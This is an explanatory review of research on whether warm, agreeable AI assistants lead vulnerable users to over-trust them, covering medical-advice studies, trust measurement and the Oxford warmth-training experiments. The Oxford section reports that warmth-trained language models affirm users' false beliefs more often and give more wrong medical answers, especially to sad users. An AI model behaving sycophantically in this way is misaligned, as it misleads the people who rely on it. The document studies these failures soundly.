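# Warm and agreeable AI assistants and the risk of over-trust among vulnerable users

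## What over-trust, warmth and vulnerability mean

People use chatbots and voice assistants for answers, reminders and company, and developers usually make them friendly and obliging. Critics argue that this manner leads some people, especially those who are old, lonely, ill or cognitively impaired, to believe wrong answers and rely on the system more than is good for them. Defenders reply that many of the same people would get little use or comfort from a cold machine. Psychologists, computer scientists and doctors have studied the question, but they do not always mean the same thing by "trust" or "warmth".

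A 79-year-old woman who lives alone, has asthma and takes a blood thinner for an irregular heartbeat might ask her smart speaker what would help her headache. The reply, in a kind voice, begins with a word of sympathy and then recommends ibuprofen. She thanks the speaker and goes to the medicine cabinet. Ibuprofen is a sensible choice for most people with a headache, but it can cause serious bleeding when taken with a blood thinner, and it can trigger an attack in some people with asthma.

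The woman is invented, but her question is nearly identical to one that Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues (2018) wrote for *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, a laboratory study of Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant. Fifty-four volunteers put medical questions to the assistants in their own words and reported what they would do next. An internist and a pharmacist then judged the worst harm that could result. Of the 168 completed tasks, 49 (29%) ended in a plan that could have harmed a patient, including 27 that could have killed one. Today's assistants run on large language models, systems that learn from vast amounts of text to produce fluent replies. They are far more capable, so those rates are out of date, but the way the potential harm arose is still instructive. In 13 of the 44 potentially harmful cases that the team analysed,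 the person had asked a complete and correct question, then acted on wrong or partial information.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, a person's sense that a system will serve them well. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Bickmore and colleagues, for example, asked volunteers to rate their trust in each assistant from 1 to 7. Reliance is what the person does with the output, such as taking the ibuprofen. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) makes the same distinction, treating reliance as a behaviour that trust influences. But Desai, Dubiel and colleagues (2024) complained in *CUI@CHI 2024*, a proposal for a workshop on conversational interfaces, that their field had no generally accepted definition of trust.

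Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, define trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another", a definition borrowed from research on trust between people. They divide it into cognitive trust, which is confidence that the other party is able, and affective trust, which is belief that the other party means well. The woman with the headache may have had plenty of affective trust and never considered whether the speaker knew anything about blood thinners.

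Over-trust is trust greater than the system's actual reliability warrants. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the field, takes from earlier work on automation the idea that appropriate trust is a match between perceived and actual performance. Identifying over-trust therefore requires knowing both how much people trust a system and how reliable it is, and a questionnaire measures only the first. Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026), in *Who wants to be nagged by AI?*, played 70 Americans aged 60 to 83 either a kindly or a brusque version of a fictional home assistant called Robin. The kindly version earned a median trust rating of 3.75 out of 5, and the brusque one 3.35. The study did not vary whether Robin was right, so we can't tell whether the higher rating reflects over-trust. If Robin were nearly always right, the people who heard the brusque version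 would be trusting it too little. Ratings of "reliance" were also higher for the kindly version, but they too came from a questionnaire, so they measure attitude rather than behavior.

An experiment can detect over-trust only if the chatbot makes errors that the researchers know about. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that suggested a wrong answer to three of them. People who trusted chatbots more did better when the suggestion was right and worse when it was wrong. Across all six questions, trust had no detectable effect on accuracy.

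Overreliance means accepting an answer from the system when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one when it is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this distinction to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote of the misuse and disuse of automation. It also notes that people who overrely seldom mean to hand over responsibility.

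If the woman had already decided on ibuprofen before she asked, however, the reply did not change her choice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first answer matches the machine's advice. It counts over-reliance only when a person switches from a right answer to a wrong one after receiving wrong advice. This definition is stricter than the common one, which counts any accepted wrong answer, and researchers can apply it only if they record the person's first answer.

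A person who follows a source that is right 95 times in 100 will sometimes be unlucky and accept a wrong answer, and may have been reasonable to do so. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore compares how often a person follows the AI with how often a rational decision-maker would. It then separates the losses caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from those caused by misjudging, case by case, whether the AI or the human is more likely to be right. People who accept everything from a good system lack the skill of judging individual cases. They will score well, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) classes their behavior as compliance rather than appropriate reliance.

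Dependence takes longer to develop. It means continued use that a person finds hard to reduce, or that displaces other people or sources. Desai and colleagues list addiction and a loss of agency among the possible results of over-trust, but over-trust and dependence can each occur without the other. A person can be badly misled once and never use the assistant again, or become dependent on one whose answers are all correct.

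### Warmth, agreement and human-likeness

Warmth is a manner that conveys friendliness, care and good intent, whatever the content. The term comes from social psychology. In *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (2002), Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues proposed the stereotype content model, in which stereotypes of groups vary along two main dimensions, warmth and competence. In this model, people pity groups they see as warm but not competent and envy groups they see as competent but cold. Fiske, Cuddy and Glick extended the model to encounters in general in *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (2007). They proposed that people first judge whether a stranger means well or ill, then whether the stranger can act on that intent.

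Researchers have since applied both dimensions, and the questionnaires that measure them, to machines. In *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?*, a 2021 experiment, people rated a robot's warmth with words like "friendly", "well-intentioned" and "sincere", and its competence with words like "capable" and "intelligent". The experimenters removed the word "trustworthy" from the original warmth scale, because a warmth scale that includes it will correlate with trust whatever the robot does. Samson and Zaleskiewicz, by contrast, kept the word when they checked whether their warm AI partner had come across as warm.

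The same two studies of AI use "warm" to mean different things. Samson and Zaleskiewicz conveyed warmth only through a description, telling players that their partner in a money game wanted what was best for them. Yazan and colleagues made their chatbot warm by adding emojis and opening every answer with "Amazing question!". "Neutral" conditions in this literature are seldom cold. Yazan and colleagues' plain chatbot, which they had given no particular style, averaged 4.78 on a seven-point warmth scale, compared with 5.66 for the warm one.

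Agreeableness is closely related to warmth. It is one of the Big Five personality traits, and designers can now write it into an assistant's instructions. Mathur and colleagues define it as being "kind, sympathetic, cooperative, warm, honest, and considerate". Because this definition includes honesty, a neighbour who was agreeable in this sense would tell the woman not to take the ibuprofen. In the Robin study, participants rated the agreeable version more likeable but not more intelligent, which fits the idea that people judge warmth and competence separately.

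A sycophantic system shifts the content of its answer towards what the user believes or wants to hear. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026) compares four versions of a chatbot, which either paid compliments or did not, and either moved towards the user's opinion or stayed balanced. It treats compliments and shifting opinions as two sides of sycophancy. It is clearer to use the word only for the shift in opinion, because either can occur without the other. Suppose the woman had said that ibuprofen was surely safe with her pills. A curt "Correct" would be sycophantic but not warm, provided the system would have answered differently had she kept her opinion to herself. A gentle reply that thanked her for checking and sent her to a pharmacist would be warm but not sycophantic. The reply she received in the kitchen was warm and wrong, but she had offered no opinion for it to move towards.

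Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026), in *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, similarly distinguish the evidence an assistant cites when explaining itself from the personality of its delivery. A terse explanation and an enthusiastic one can rest on the same facts.

Warmth also differs from human-likeness. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a 2024 review, covers anthropomorphism, the tendency to ascribe human qualities to machines, under a separate heading from warmth and competence. In *Calm beats cute*, an experiment with companion robots for breathing exercises, a robot did not have to look like a person to seem warm. An animal-like robot averaged 4.12 for warmth, about level with two humanoid designs at 4.00 and 3.91, while a machine-like one averaged 2.35.

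### Who is vulnerable, and when

A vulnerable user is someone whose age, health, isolation, distress or inexperience makes errors harder to notice or more harmful. Some of these conditions are lasting, such as dementia, which may leave a person unable to remember yesterday's answer well enough to see that today's contradicts it. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that broadly accurate information can still be unsafe for an older patient if it overlooks cognitive change, frailty, a long list of medicines or dependence on a caregiver. The ibuprofen answer is an example, since it would have been adequate for most people who asked.

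Other vulnerability comes from a person's situation and may pass when the situation changes. A retired pharmacist would have caught the ibuprofen at once, but might accept anything a chatbot said about probate law, especially in the weeks after a spouse's death. Loneliness can also make people vulnerable if they have only the assistant to ask. Task difficulty is the best documented of these situations, and *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites several studies that link harder tasks with stronger overreliance. Feeling familiar with a subject doesn't always protect people, however. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who rated themselves more familiar with a topic were more likely to go along with the chatbot's wrong answer.

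Age alone is a poor guide to who is vulnerable. Among the participants in that experiment, who were aged 19 to 78, older people did score lower on knowledge of chatbots, but the correlation was only −0.20, so age accounted for about 4% of the variation. Differences within an age group can be much larger. For *Are older adults using ChatGPT for medical advice?*, Reading Turchioe, Shamnath and colleagues (2026) surveyed 574 Americans aged 50 and over and found that 63% had used ChatGPT for medical information. The odds of doing so were 2.36 times as high for people with inadequate health literacy, meaning trouble understanding and using health information, as for the rest. Desai and colleagues suggest that older people may be at more risk because they may know less about AI, which is a reason to ask people about their familiarity with AI rather than their age. The 54 volunteers who tried Siri,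 Alexa and Google Assistant and produced 49 potentially harmful plans between them had an average age of 42, and 52 of them had adequate health literacy.

According to *An exploratory semantic analysis of age-related stereotypes in OpenAI's GPT 4o model*, research with the stereotype content model has found that people see older adults as warm but not competent. A safeguard that treats everyone past 65 as easily fooled would build that stereotype into the product. Dementia and long medicine lists become more common with age, so age is somewhat useful as a first hint, but a designer or doctor can usually ask about those things directly.

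### When extra agreement helps and when it harms

If a warm tone makes people accept more of what an assistant tells them, they will accept more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Whether they end up better informed is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose every question has a yes or no answer, so that anyone who rejects a wrong answer is left with the right one. Let p be the assistant's accuracy, a_right the rate at which the user accepts its right answers, and a_wrong the rate at which the user accepts its wrong ones. Then:

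user's accuracy = p × a_right + (1 − p) × (1 − a_wrong)

The first term covers questions where the assistant is right and the user accepts its answer, and the second covers questions where it is wrong and the user rejects its answer. An overall acceptance rate would not be enough, because accuracy also depends on which answers the user accepts. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example where people's accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which of the AI's answers they overrode.

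Now put in some invented numbers. With a neutral tone, a user accepts 87.5% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. A warm tone raises these to 95% and 60%. If the assistant is right 80% of the time, the neutral tone gives 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 82%. The other results follow in the same way:

| | Assistant right 80% of the time | Assistant right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 82% | 76.5% |
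| Warm tone | 84% | 73% |

The warm tone changes both users' behaviour by the same amount, but it helps the user of the better assistant and hurts the user of the worse one. It raises acceptance by 7.5 percentage points when the assistant is right and by 20 when it is wrong. If p is the share of cases in which the assistant is right, the benefit and harm balance when p × 0.075 = (1 − p) × 0.20, at a p of about 0.73. The user is better off with the warm tone if the assistant is right more often than that, and with the neutral tone if it is right less often.

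Real assistants have fallen on both sides of such a line. *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information*, a review from March 2026, cites one study in which ChatGPT-4 scored about 84% on drug dosages and another in which ChatGPT answered drug inquiries with 50% accuracy. Current models do better, but p still has to be estimated for each kind of question rather than for a product as a whole. For older voice assistants, *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (2021) reports rates of wrong health information from 8% to 86% in studies on different topics. Accuracy also affects what laboratory studies can show. Yazan and colleagues made their chatbot wrong half the time, which works well for detecting overreliance but is a poor guide to the net effect of an assistant that is usually right.

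The example also shows a weakness in one common test. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* lists an acceptance rate higher than the system's accuracy as one sign of excessive reliance. With the better assistant, the warm tone leads the user to accept 88% of all answers when only 80% are right. The user now relies too much by that test, but is right more often than before.

The reasoning so far treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is seldom true for a vulnerable user. A woman who wrongly refuses a safe painkiller has a headache for an afternoon, but if she wrongly accepts ibuprofen, she may bleed. If the second mistake is five times as bad as the first and the other numbers stay the same, the assistant has to be right about 93% of the time before its warm tone helps her.

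## The argument that a warm manner leads vulnerable people to over-trust

Critics of warm assistants think warmth can make answers less accurate and can also make users worse at judging them. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, training an assistant to be warm may make it more likely to wrongly recommend ibuprofen to a woman with a headache who takes a blood thinner, and its kind tone may make her less likely to ask whether the two drugs are safe together.

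Laid out in full, the argument has seven steps, and a study could contradict any of them.

| | Claim | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developers make assistants warm because users prefer them that way. | Users offered both kinds choose the plainer one, or developers turn out to have had other reasons. |
| 2 | People apply social rules to machines that talk. | People respond in the same way whatever the machine's manner. |
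| 3 | Signs of good intent stand in for a check of competence, and politeness makes contradiction awkward. | People judge a warm assistant's ability as carefully as a plain one's and correct it as readily. |
| 4 | Users therefore check less or agree more. | People accept the same share of planted errors from both. |
| 5 | Warm systems may also be wrong more often. | A model makes no more errors after training for warmth than before. |
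| 6 | Repeated use turns comfort into dependence. | Over months, use levels off or falls, and people keep their other contacts. |
| 7 | Isolation, cognitive decline or inexperience makes each step stronger. | Warmth changes the behaviour of vulnerable people no more than anyone else's. |

A warm manner could harm users in two ways. It may lead people to check the assistant's answers less or agree with them more, so that its existing errors do more damage. Warm systems may also be wrong more often, which would leave users worse off even if their habits stayed the same.

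The invented numbers used earlier can illustrate how the routes combine. With an assistant that was right 80% of the time, a warm tone raised the user's accuracy from 82% to 84%. If training for warmth also lowered the assistant's accuracy to 75%, a user who responded to the warmth as before would be right 81.3% of the time, and one unaffected by it would be right 80.6% of the time. A reminder to check the answer might improve the user's habits, but it wouldn't make the assistant's answer more accurate.

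### From ELIZA to language models

The worry is as old as chatbots. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that turned people's typed remarks back into questions, as a psychotherapist might. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) quotes his reason for choosing that setting: a psychiatrist who asks to hear about San Francisco's fishing fleet seems interested rather than ignorant. Weizenbaum warned that ELIZA easily created an "illusion of understanding, hence perhaps of judgment deserving of credibility". In 1976, in a passage quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, he wrote of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", not in a vulnerable minority. But ELIZA mostly asked questions, so it gave people little advice to over-trust.

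*The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) offered a theory that supports this worry. It held that people's dealings with computers are "fundamentally social and natural", that this is true of everyone, and that thinking about it does not stop it. Researchers call the theory "computers are social actors", or CASA. Its supporters tested it by repeating well-established experiments on how people treat each other, with a computer in place of one of the people. In the best-known case, from 1994, a computer taught students some facts, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Ten students who rated the computer on the same machine gave it 5.6 out of 10, while ten who rated it on an identical machine in another room gave it 4.5. The first group seemed to give the higher rating out of politeness to the computer.

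Timothy Bickmore, who later led the study of dangerous medical answers from Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant, had earlier tried to put these social responses to good use. *It's just like you talk to a friend*, a 2005 paper by Bickmore, Caruso and colleagues, describes a "relational agent", a program that builds a long-term social bond with its user. The agent, Laura, was an animated exercise adviser that made small talk, offered sympathy, referred back to earlier conversations and set walking goals. Ten patients of a Boston clinic for older adults had Laura at home for two months, while 11 others received only a pedometer and printed advice. The 21 participants had an average age of 74, and 19 of them had low reading literacy. Laura's users rated their trust in it at 6.4 out of 7. Their daily step count rose by an estimated 411 steps each week, compared with 84 in the other group.

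The trial shows that Laura worked better than leaflets, but it does not show whether warmth was the reason. Bickmore and colleagues also report an earlier trial that tested the effect of warmth separately. In it, 101 students and staff at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent 30 days with the full Laura, a version without the sympathy and small talk, or no Laura at all. People felt a stronger bond with the warm version, but they did not exercise more than people who had the plain one.

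Mathur and colleagues gave the argument its current form when they introduced their test of Robin, the fictional home assistant. They wrote that developers often make assistants based on language models highly agreeable to keep people engaged, and that this can reduce scrutiny and promote overreliance. Language models have also made the second route to harm possible. Laura's developers scripted its sympathy and took its educational material from public sources such as the National Institutes of Health, so a kinder Laura would have given the same information. A language model learns its manner and content together, so training that changes one can change the other.

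### Evidence for and against the steps

The easiest claim to support is that users like warmth. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2025), in *Personality over Precision*, surveyed 173 Americans about ChatGPT and Google. Respondents rated their agreement that they would prefer ChatGPT because it is humanlike, "despite incorrect or misleading information". People who used both services every day averaged 3.5 out of 5, and people who used only Google daily averaged 2.7. But agreeing with a survey statement has no consequences, and the same people might care much more about accuracy when asking about a dose of medicine. The survey also doesn't prove that developers were responding to this demand.

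The evidence for CASA is weaker than its fame suggests. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with the self-praising tutor with 132 people, and both groups rated it 5.7. Heyselaar suggests that people may respond socially to a technology only while it is new, or that they may now assume all computers share their data, in which case the group in the next room was being polite too. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an online record of replications, lists one attempt to repeat a related study from 1999, and it failed. In *One size fits all?*, from January 2026, people treated robots less considerately than they treat humans.

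Critics of warm assistants can accept these results, because their argument requires only that a machine's manner changes how people respond, not that people treat machines just as they treat each other. Heyselaar's tutor had no voice or face and called itself "this computer", as in the original experiment, so it tells us little about a speaker that offers sympathy for a headache. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, which partly repeated a 2019 study, found that a conversational style still gave a chatbot more social presence, the sense of dealing with someone, although the effects were generally smaller than in the earlier study. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that CASA will hold for chatbots because they are still new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. If novelty is the reason, the effect should fade as people get used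 to chatbots.

A kind manner could affect whether someone believes a medical answer because, according to *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review, people come to trust machines through analogy and feeling as well as analysis. Someone who knows nothing about blood thinners can't do much analysis, but she can notice that the assistant sounds like a good nurse and is pleasant to talk to. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) reports that people judge polite systems more trustworthy even when the politeness serves no social function. The Robin results also fit this account, since the kindly version earned more trust without seeming more intelligent. However, the difference in trust was clear only for routine reminders. Mathur and colleagues could not detect one for emergency alerts. With 35 people hearing each version, they might have missed a small effect, or people may pay less attention to tone in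 an emergency.

There is less support for the idea that politeness makes it awkward to contradict an assistant. The tutor experiment measured something very close to this, and Heyselaar's participants did not show this awkwardness. Laura's users could disagree with its advice but could not tell it so, because the touch screen offered only a menu of ready-made replies. One user complained, "I could never explain." Users made mistakes in 49% of the step counts they entered, and for two of them the mistakes led the program to set unrealistically high goals. Another user said of a 10,000-step target, "no way could I do that", and thought Laura had not understood her condition.

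Researchers can test whether people check a warm assistant less by planting errors in its answers. It is simpler to test whether warmth changes the answers themselves, because researchers can train a model to be warmer and ask it the same questions before and after, without recruiting users.

The early evidence on dependence goes against the critics. Laura's users typically talked to it every day in the first week and once or twice a week by the end. Heyselaar cites a study in which people's sense of intimacy with a chatbot fell over three weeks. Laura did not make its users less lonely, but one included her granddaughter in the sessions and another showed Laura to her friends, which suggests it was not displacing their relationships. Still, Laura ran on a script, and many users found it repetitive. A language model can keep producing new conversation for years, so boredom may no longer protect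 users from dependence. Desai and colleagues expect emotional bonds to deepen as conversational ability improves, and people to suffer more when a system breaks down, but short experiments can't test this prediction. In their later study of Robin, Mathur and colleagues cite work in which older adults' preferences about an assistant's personality differed between a brief laboratory session and longer use at home.

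The argument requires warmth to change vulnerable people's behaviour more than it changes other people's. Testing this takes a warm and a plain version of an assistant, with both groups using each. Finding that lonely or confused people make more mistakes with an assistant would not be enough. Some evidence on age points the other way. Theune, ten Ham and Heuvelman, in *Can You Teach an Old Dog New Tricks?*, found that older adults thought an animated presenter less friendly and likeable than younger people did, and strongly preferred a human. In the survey by Yazan and colleagues, people aged 30 to 40 trusted ChatGPT most. Personality may matter more than age. In the first Robin study, more agreeable participants were harsher on the brusque version but no fonder of the kindly one. None of these findings address isolation or cognitive decline, and the Laura trial excluded people with significant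 cognitive impairment.

### The case for warmth

Defenders of warm assistants compare them with no assistant at all, because an accurate but curt one can't help someone who has stopped using it. Half of Laura's ten users had never used a computer, yet they found the system easy to use, and one was grateful for the reminders because "I don't have anybody who will tell me what to do". Bickmore and colleagues point out that many older people can hold a face-to-face conversation despite significant cognitive impairment. For some of them, a machine that talks and reacts like a person may be the only kind they can use.

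The Robin study gives this argument some support. Participants' median intention to adopt the assistant was 5.75 out of 7 for the kindly version and 5.25 for the brusque one, and the paper takes its title from a participant who asked who would want an AI to nag them. But the brusque Robin was rude, with what participants called "unnecessary digs". The result is a good reason not to build a rude assistant, but people might be quite happy with a plain, civil one.

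Patience and respect also have value apart from their effect on accuracy. A man who asks for the fifth time what a tablet is for deserves a civil answer, and nobody thinks nurses should be brusque to keep their patients alert. Critics can reply that a nurse's kindness is evidence of concern, whereas a machine produces the same words without feeling any concern. Bickmore and colleagues addressed the charge that this is deceptive. They had introduced Laura as a cartoon character, and its script included periodic reminders that it was "just a computer character with limited capabilities". Even so, eight of the ten users came to see Laura as something between a computer and a person. One said that "sometimes you forget and think she's a real person".

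According to the same paper, a persuasive assistant that respects a person's autonomy must leave them free to decide whether to use it and whether to take its advice. It must mainly inform their choices, and may press a point only when they are clearly making an unhealthy decision. Warmth could weaken the freedom to refuse. If a kind manner makes people less inclined to question advice, they will less often see a reason to refuse it, even though they still can.

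The critics' argument also raises a problem of autonomy. A company that gave everyone over 70 a sterner assistant for their own good would be denying them something it allows younger customers, and acting on a doubtful picture of old age. In *Circumspect Users*, Barros Pena, Clarke and colleagues (2021) interviewed 20 retired people in the UK, aged 63 to 90, about the technology they had used over their lives. The paper describes them as critical adopters, who use digital technology cautiously and keep it out of some parts of their lives. They were cautious because technology had repeatedly left them feeling less competent and less in control. *The Wisdom of Older Technology (Non)Users* draws on conversations with 14 people aged 66 to 86 around Dundee, who used even familiar tools without really trusting them. In *HCI and Older Adults*, Lazar, Brewer and Knowles describe a wider revolt in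 their field, which gathered pace in the 2010s, against research that treated older people as incapable, all alike and in need of care.

This work is strong evidence against the idea that old age makes people gullible, but it does less to answer worries about dementia or severe loneliness. Both sets of interviews took place before today's chatbots existed, and the researchers in Dundee knew of no participant whose decline went beyond the usual range for their age. One of their findings also supports the critics. When they asked further questions of people who said they did not trust online banking, they found that these people did not trust themselves, and were uneasy about doing jobs they had once left to bankers, mortgage advisers and travel agents. Someone in that position could very much welcome a patient, courteous assistant that seems competent, and find it very hard to doubt.

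Warmth might also make people check answers more. Someone afraid of looking foolish may not question a doctor twice, but she could question a machine with what Bickmore and colleagues call "unbounded patience" as often as she liked. Their trial could not test this because Laura's users could not ask questions in their own words. If the idea is right, people who get a wrong answer from a warm assistant should ask more follow-up questions and catch the mistake more often than people who get it from a plain one. If the critics are right, the warm assistant's users should do both less often.

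## Experiments on models: does training for warmth cost accuracy?

The main evidence that warmth can make a language model less accurate comes from the Oxford Internet Institute. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to sound warmer and asked each one the same questions before and after the training. *Nature* published the study in April 2026, nine months after the team posted a first version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), whose appendix lists the results for each model. The warm models made more mistakes, but the size of the increase varied greatly between models, and a replication from October 2026 disputes how much of the increase warmth can explain.

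### Five models before and after

The five models were Meta's Llama-8B and Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and OpenAI's GPT-4o. ("8B" means 8 billion parameters, the values a model learns in training.) The researchers took their training examples from a public collection of conversations donated by ChatGPT users. They chose 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 replies, with equal shares of factual questions, advice, creative writing, computer code, refusals and other requests. GPT-4o then rewrote every reply as if it came from the user's "closest and most supportive friend". The researchers told it to use empathy, reassurance and an inclusive "we", and to leave all the facts unchanged. They compared 50 rewritten replies with the originals to check that the facts were the same.

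They then fine-tuned each model on the rewritten conversations, continuing its training until its replies resembled the examples. They measured warmth by calculating how much more likely each reply would be after words like "My friend said" than after words like "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the examples and then levelled off, so they tested the models from the end of the second pass. Human raters also found these models' replies warmer.

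All the test questions had checkable answers. The team took 500 from each of three standard sets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions). It reworded the medical questions to sound like a worried relative, so "a 15-year-old boy" might become "my brother". Another 125 questions, from a set the team calls Disinfo, dealt with conspiracy theories. GPT-4o marked the answers, and it agreed with one human marker on 90% of a sample and with another on 86%. The marking was lenient, since an answer passed if any part of it matched the correct one.

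Before the warmth training, the models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. Afterwards the error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points, which lowers p in the formula for a user's accuracy. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's short summary of the study, gives a medical example. If someone asks whether coughing prevents a heart attack, most models will answer that this is a hoax, but a warmer one might reply that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

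The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, an increase in error rates of 10 to 30 percentage points. A press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), changed this to "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", which is too low as a relative increase because errors rose by an average of 60% from their starting level. The range in the abstract describes the paper's worse results rather than its typical ones. In the appendix, accuracy fell by at least 10 points in about a third of the 90 combinations of model and question type, mostly with Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B. On plain questions, Mistral-Small lost 15.1 points, Qwen-32B 9.7, Llama-70B 4.8, GPT-4o 4.1 and Llama-8B 0.25.

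### Sadness and false beliefs

People seldom talk to a chatbot in exam questions. The team therefore repeated the tests with an extra remark from the user, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", or with a mistaken opinion about the answer, or with both. Averaging the appendix's figures for the five models gives these error rates:

| What the user added to the question | Original models | Warm models |
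|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.7% | 25.4% |
| Sadness | 19.3% | 30.6% |
| A false belief | 23.5% | 32.1% |
| Sadness and a false belief | 24.2% | 38.9% |

Sadness alone made almost no difference to the original models, but it added about five points to the warm models' error rate. This is the result that matters most for vulnerable users, but it did not hold for every model. The gap between the warm and original versions of Qwen-32B grew from 9.7 points to 20.8. The gap also widened for both Llamas, but it narrowed for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o. GPT-4o was the most accurate of the five, so stronger models may be less affected by a user's sadness, though one model is weak evidence for that. Anger, happiness and expressions of closeness did not reliably change the gap, and admiration for the model reduced it.

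Ibrahim and colleagues also report that warm models were about 40% more likely, in relative terms, to affirm a false belief. Across all questions in which the user stated a false belief, the error rate rose from about 24% to about 35%.

Most of that rise reflects a general loss of accuracy rather than sycophancy, because the warm models already made more mistakes than the originals when the user expressed no opinion. For instance, when asked to name the deadliest war in which the United States took no part, one warm version of GPT-4o chose the Second World War and added that the United States had played a significant role in it. The team's statistical analysis puts the gap between warm and original models at 7.6 points when the user stated no belief and 11.0 when the user stated a false one. Only the difference, about 3.4 points, reflects answers that shifted further towards the user's opinion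 because of the warmth training.

### The cold models

Fine-tuning can impair a model whatever its examples teach, so the team needed to show that training for warmth specifically caused the drop in accuracy. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. The warm models gave shorter answers, which were slightly more likely to be wrong, but adjusting for length reduced the average loss only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

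The most informative control was to train models to be cold instead of warm. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Compared with the original models, the cold models had error rates between 3 percentage points higher and 13 points lower, depending on the model and the question. On plain questions, the original Qwen-32B was right 83% of the time, compared with 81% after cold training and 73% after warm training. When the user was sad and held a false belief, it was right 77% of the time both originally and after cold training, but only 49% after warm training.

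The warm and cold training used the same conversations, so the topics can't explain the difference in accuracy. Errors that GPT-4o introduced while rewriting the replies probably can't explain it either. According to the first version of the paper, the team made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so any facts lost in the warm rewriting should also have been missing from the cold replies.

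But cold training evidently had an effect of its own. It raised Llama-70B's accuracy on plain questions from 78% to 85%, perhaps because it taught the model to get to the point. The cold models are therefore not a neutral baseline. Comparing them with the warm models shows that style matters, but not how much of the warm models' loss of accuracy comes from warmth and how much from fine-tuning in general. The team also didn't train a cold version of Mistral-Small, which had lost the most accuracy on plain questions.

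Refusals complicate the medical results. Except on conspiracy theories, the error rates exclude questions that a model declined to answer. The original Llama-70B declined medical questions 633 times and the cold version 710 times, but the warm version did so only 50 times. Some of the warm version's extra mistakes may therefore have come on questions that the other versions declined. This can't explain the results for Qwen-32B, which rarely declined in any version. Getting a wrong answer instead of a refusal also matters to a patient.

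### A replication with unaltered replies

A better comparison would be a model fine-tuned on the same kind of conversations with the original replies. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They assembled 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and fine-tuned three small models (about 8 billion parameters each) on either the original replies or warm rewrites of them.

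Training on the unaltered replies lowered accuracy about as much as training on the warm rewrites. On average across the three models, scores fell by about 7 points on TruthfulQA, 7 on TriviaQA and 5 on MedQA with the unaltered replies, and by about 6, 7 and 5 with the warm rewrites. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a mismatch between the training and the tests. The training conversations are long and rambling, while the tests consist of single factual questions, and training on such conversations makes a model worse at answering those questions.

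This is a serious objection to the Oxford figures, at least for small models. Llama-8B, the only model both teams used, was also the only one that lost general knowledge in the Oxford study. But the objection doesn't explain the results of the cold control, in which larger models trained on the same conversations performed very differently depending on the style of the replies. The replication also had models answer TruthfulQA and MedQA by picking from a list, whereas the Oxford models wrote free replies, in which a warm manner can much more easily blur the answer. Until someone trains larger models on unaltered replies and tests them in conversation, it will remain uncertain how much of the accuracy loss is due to warmth itself.

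The replication provides even less evidence about sycophancy. In its test, models had to either agree or disagree with the user, and all three agreed more than 93% of the time before any fine-tuning, so training for warmth had little room to make them more sycophantic.

Its results on emotion are more useful. When the team added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to questions, Llama-8B's accuracy on a set of medical reasoning problems fell from 43% to 29%. Sometimes the model sent the user to a crisis service instead of answering the question. A distressed person can evidently get a worse medical answer even from a model that, like this one, has had no warmth training.

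### Why warmth might bring errors with it

Ibrahim and colleagues offer two explanations for the link but don't test either in their experiments. The first is that people who want to keep a relationship friendly soften hard truths, avoid contradiction and tell white lies, so affectionate language and evasive content often appear together in the text that models learn from. Training that strengthens one may strengthen the other.

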